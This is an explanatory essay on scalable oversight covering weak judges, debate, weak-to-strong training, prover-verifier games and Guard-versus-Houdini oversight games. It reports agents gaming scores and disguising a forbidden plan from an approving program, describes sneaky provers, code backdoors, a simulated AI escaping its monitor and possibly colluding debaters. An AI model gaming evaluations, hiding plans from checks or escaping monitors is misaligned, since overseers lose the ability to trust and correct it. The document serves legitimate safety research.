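Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

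A monitor found agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that had to approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

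The contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' study is striking, but it isn't a clean test of the evaluator because the tasks also differed. Anthropic's agents could try a new idea every half hour, while the agents in the other study each had to produce one coherent piece of research over several days. Still, quick feedback was possible only because people had already worked out what deception or sycophancy looks like and built benchmarks for it, and most of the human understanding went into that earlier work.

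Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research without such measures. If a new kind of misbehaviour appears and nobody has a benchmark for it, the agents have nothing to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility. Automated researchers might produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with a mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then release the model believing the problem was solved. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help.

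## Experiments in which a weaker judge grades a stronger system

If automated researchers become better at research than people, everyone who checks their work will be a weaker judge than the system that produced it. Researchers can already test this situation on a small scale. They give a judge a more capable system's output on questions to which the researchers know the answers, and count how often the judge is right. Some weak judges do little better than guessing, while others do nearly as well as an expert.

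### Marking questions the judge can't answer

On 1 April 2023 Abigail leases some telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 at once, $9,000 after a year and another $9,000 at the end. How much of this is an expense in her accounts for 2023? It is $7,875, because she has to spread the $21,000 total evenly over 24 months, nine of which fall in 2023. Someone who doesn't know this rule could easily accept the answer $3,000, which is what she paid that year.

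Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 160 business and finance questions from financial professionals, who needed about an hour to write and check each question and its answer. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six language models answered all the questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. Since each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could compare how it marked those it had got right with how it marked those it had got wrong.

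They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives about 0. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.78 means that the judge agrees with the experts 89% of the time, and 0.30 means 65%. These are the results for GPT-4o when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

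| What GPT-4o could compare the pair with | Kappa on questions it had got right | Kappa on questions it had got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| an expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's main problem in marking the questions it got wrong was probably that it didn't know the answer. When given an expert's answer, it marked them almost as well as the other questions, though they may also have been harder to mark. Its own answer didn't help on these questions because it was comparing the pair with a wrong answer.

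The reference answer has to be right, but a person doesn't have to write it. Answers written by GPT-4o and verified by experts worked nearly as well as the experts' own, while subtly wrong answers were worse than no reference. Flawed references occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

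Given an expert's answer, even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better than GPT-4o could without one. So a weak judge can do the grading once a person has spent an hour on the question. A newer judge could answer more of these questions without help, but people also want judges for newer systems and harder questions, including some that nobody has answered yet.

Results in law are similar. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This would fit Krumdick and colleagues' results if the grader knew the law no better than the models that took the exam.

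### How much expert marking a weak judge can replace

A developer can estimate how good a new model is by having a weak judge mark every answer, having experts mark a small sample of the same answers, and using the sample to correct the judge's errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this saves little expert marking if the judge is no more accurate than the model.

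Suppose the model gets 80% of its answers right, and the judge agrees with the experts on 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verdicts are:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 right answers | 640 | 160 |
| 200 wrong answers | 40 | 160 |

The judge approves 680 answers, so it puts the model's score at 68%, which is 12 points too low. The developer could measure this gap with an expert sample and add it back. But the judge approves some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, so the gap is hard to measure. In this example, measuring it to a given precision takes about 16% more expert marking than measuring the model's score directly, without the judge.

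She can do better by giving the judge's verdicts less weight. The most she can gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts':

value of each expert label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ² is about 0.26, so each expert label used with the judge can replace at most 1.36 expert labels used alone. Even if the judge marks millions of answers, about 735 expert labels are still needed to match the precision of 1,000 used alone.

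The theorem limits ρ² to at most one half when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels the developer needs.

Counting mistakes shows roughly why. Wrong answers that the judge approves count as mistakes for both the model and the judge. The model's other mistakes are the wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the judge's other mistakes are the right answers that it rejects. So if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones, and a rejected answer is no more likely to be wrong than right. In the most favourable kind of case, a model gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge catches all ten mistakes but also rejects ten right answers. The label value is then 1.98, just under the limit.

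The proof assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong and that the experts mark a random sample. The correction must also be unbiased, so that it gives the true score on average whatever errors the judge makes. The comparison between judge and model makes sense only if marking an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where checking is much easier, as with factors of a large number, the judge can be far more accurate than the model, and the limit doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert labels needed to as little as a quarter.

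The best possible savings calculated on two real benchmarks were nearly always below a factor of two, and often well below it. The main exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tries to make weak judges more useful by including their error rates in the estimate. If the developer knew that her judge approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, she could use its score of 68% to calculate the system's true accuracy of 80% without any new expert labels. But a judge's error rates can change from one model to the next, so someone still has to check that they hold for the new model.

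Without any correction, a weak judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, of which 84 are right. Model A gets those 84 right and six more, for a total of 90. Model B gets the same 84 right and twelve more, for a total of 96. Each model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so the judge gives A 94 and B 88, even though B is better. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this when Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% on a test of general knowledge called MMLU, marked the ten leading models on that test and put them badly out of order.

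The same judge can still help choose answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge approves 680, of which 640 (94%) are right, compared with 80% of the full set. That would be a good result for a single round of selection, though a long search could undo the gain.

### Two debaters and a judge who hasn't read the story

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping a weak judge by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. If one makes a false claim, the other can win by exposing it. The judge then only has to follow the argument, which may be easier than finding the answer.

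*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo had the whole story, and each argued for one of two possible answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question and the debate. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

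| Help for the judge | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| one consultant | 54% | 78% |
| debate | 76% | 88% |

People who had read the stories scored 89% in an earlier study, though Khan and colleagues expect readers would do better on the questions selected for their own experiment. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotes.

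The most relevant result for evolutionary search came from making the models more persuasive. In the strongest setting, a model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. This is best-of-n with persuasiveness as the score. It made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Although choosing from 16 versions is fairly weak selection, and a reward model's errors also do little harm at that level, consultancy got worse under the same kind of selection, so the opponent in debate does seem to have made the difference.

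These judges hadn't seen the story but were able to understand it, so they could also understand a quote from it, just as a juror who wasn't at the scene can follow a witness. A judge who lacks the ability to understand the material may be in a much worse position. If two physicists disagree about a calculation, someone who knows no mathematics may not be able to tell which of them has answered the other's objection.

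The judges also had a tool that marked each quote as verified if it matched the story's text exactly. Without this, a debater could have invented a plot in which its answer was correct. So part of the evaluator was a program that only matched text, and it protected the judge from the kind of fabrication that AI paper reviewers often accept. Khan and colleagues warn that their models had been through training that encourages honesty, so debate may not work as well with deceptive ones.

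Other experiments have had less success. One from 2023 found no benefit when language models did the debating. *Neural interactive proofs* describes another in which the judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but only a little better than alone, perhaps because nobody had trained the models to debate.

### GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2

A weak judge's labels can also be used to train a stronger system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies whether people could still train AI systems too capable for them to evaluate reliably. The researchers used a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the large model on the small model's labels, which contained many mistakes.

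They also trained a second copy of the large model on the correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked with the same method, gives the formula for how much of the difference the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that reproduced all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

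When the researchers trained the large model only on the weak labels, it usually outperformed its teacher but stayed well below its own full ability. Changing the training to encourage confident answers, even where they contradicted the teacher, improved its results. With this change, according to Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a teacher at the level of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* puts the result slightly lower, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and calls the method a proof of concept.

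The student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot. If a weak teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets one in five wrong at random, the mistakes have no pattern, so the simplest thing for the student to learn is the difference between positive and negative reviews, which it largely knew already. But if the teacher labels every sarcastic review as positive, the student can learn that mistake too. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with a proof that weak supervision can work by drawing out knowledge the strong model already has.

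A weak teacher can therefore show what it wants done without supplying all the knowledge needed to do it. Weasel is at the other extreme because its evaluator has to supply every letter.

The labels were also fixed before training began, so the student could not try out answers on the teacher and learn which ones the teacher overrates. Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to do this. Burns and colleagues think that training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models unless the method is improved.

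### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 could write only "408", or it could write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and these add up to 408. Both answers are right, but a judge who can't do the whole multiplication can still check the second.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems can make its solutions harder to follow. So they set up a game in which a small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for right solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

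People benefited as well, although they took no part in the training. They got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training went on. They also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method produces a model that misleads people as well as one that helps them. (This was deliberate, whereas in ordinary training on human approval it would be an accident.)

According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, the helpful prover, whose solutions were easy to check, was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers now call this difference the legibility tax. To reduce it, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training one model to solve problems as accurately as it can, then training a second to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a weaker model can check.

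*Neural interactive proofs* argues that the game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. The game also has a practical limitation, because the training used the known answers to school mathematics problems to determine which solutions were right. The verifier was weaker than the prover, but it learned from an evaluator that made almost no mistakes.

### Guards, Houdinis and a gap of 400 points

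Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them, and vote that player out.
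- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a program so that it passes its normal tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input. The Guard inspects the code for signs of tampering.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape from the company that built it, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

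Each model gets a rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, calculated as in chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point gap there means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The researchers then looked at how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability. They expected the game rating to be flat for models too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once a model plays perfectly.

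This pattern appeared in a counting game where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can win by continuing the sequence. Once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence doesn't help. In such a game, a judge of modest ability can be good enough for any opponent, but the four oversight games showed no such ceiling.

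The slopes of the rising lines differed from game to game. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdinis much more than the Guards, because stronger Houdinis were better at writing a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

#### Bridging the gap in steps

A large gap in ability may be easier to handle in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Whether this helps depends on how much the game favours the Guard. Suppose that game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that every model is 800 points better as a Guard than as a Houdini. A Guard facing a Houdini with 1,000 more points of general ability is then 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. Adding one model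 halfway between them creates two stages. Each Guard is then 300 points ahead and wins 85% of the time, so both stages succeed 72% of the time. Using five equal stages raises this to 86%.

If the game gives the Guard no advantage, adding stages lowers the chance of success. A Guard facing a Houdini 400 points stronger wins 9% of the time in one stage. Splitting the gap into two stages of 200 points each lowers that to about 6% (24% × 24%), because both stages have to succeed.

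Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the best result for each game at a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The main debates were about common misconceptions, with no text to quote from, which may partly explain why Khan and colleagues' judges did much better.

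These percentages are projections, not counts of games, and they assume the trend lines stay straight. The figure for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the games, in which even the strongest Houdinis hardly did better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The Houdinis were also playing a role that their prompts assigned, which is very different from actually escaping. The study's method is more useful than these projections, as is its finding that the same gap in ability can matter a lot in one task and very little in another.

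### What a weak judge needs

Weak judges did well in these experiments when they had help that turned a hard question into one they could answer. The judge of Abigail's accounts only has to compare two numbers if it has an expert's answer, and a judge who hasn't read the story can use verified quotes to see what it says. Weak-to-strong training worked without such help, but the student already had the knowledge and wasn't rewarded for fooling its teacher. Judges did badly when they had to supply missing knowledge themselves, or when a single persuasive system could choose what to show them.

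Debate comes closest to dealing with faults that nobody has listed in advance. Suppose one AI system claims that a new operating system is ready for release, and another is rewarded for proving it wrong. The second might show that typing dismisses a warning before anyone can read it. The judge doesn't have to think of this test or know how to program, but must still see that dismissing the warning is a fault, which is easier for someone who knows what warnings are for.

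If the second system finds no serious faults, the judge learns much less, because there may be none or the system may not be good enough to find them. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing. Demonstrations also can't settle some disagreements, such as whether a tune is dull.
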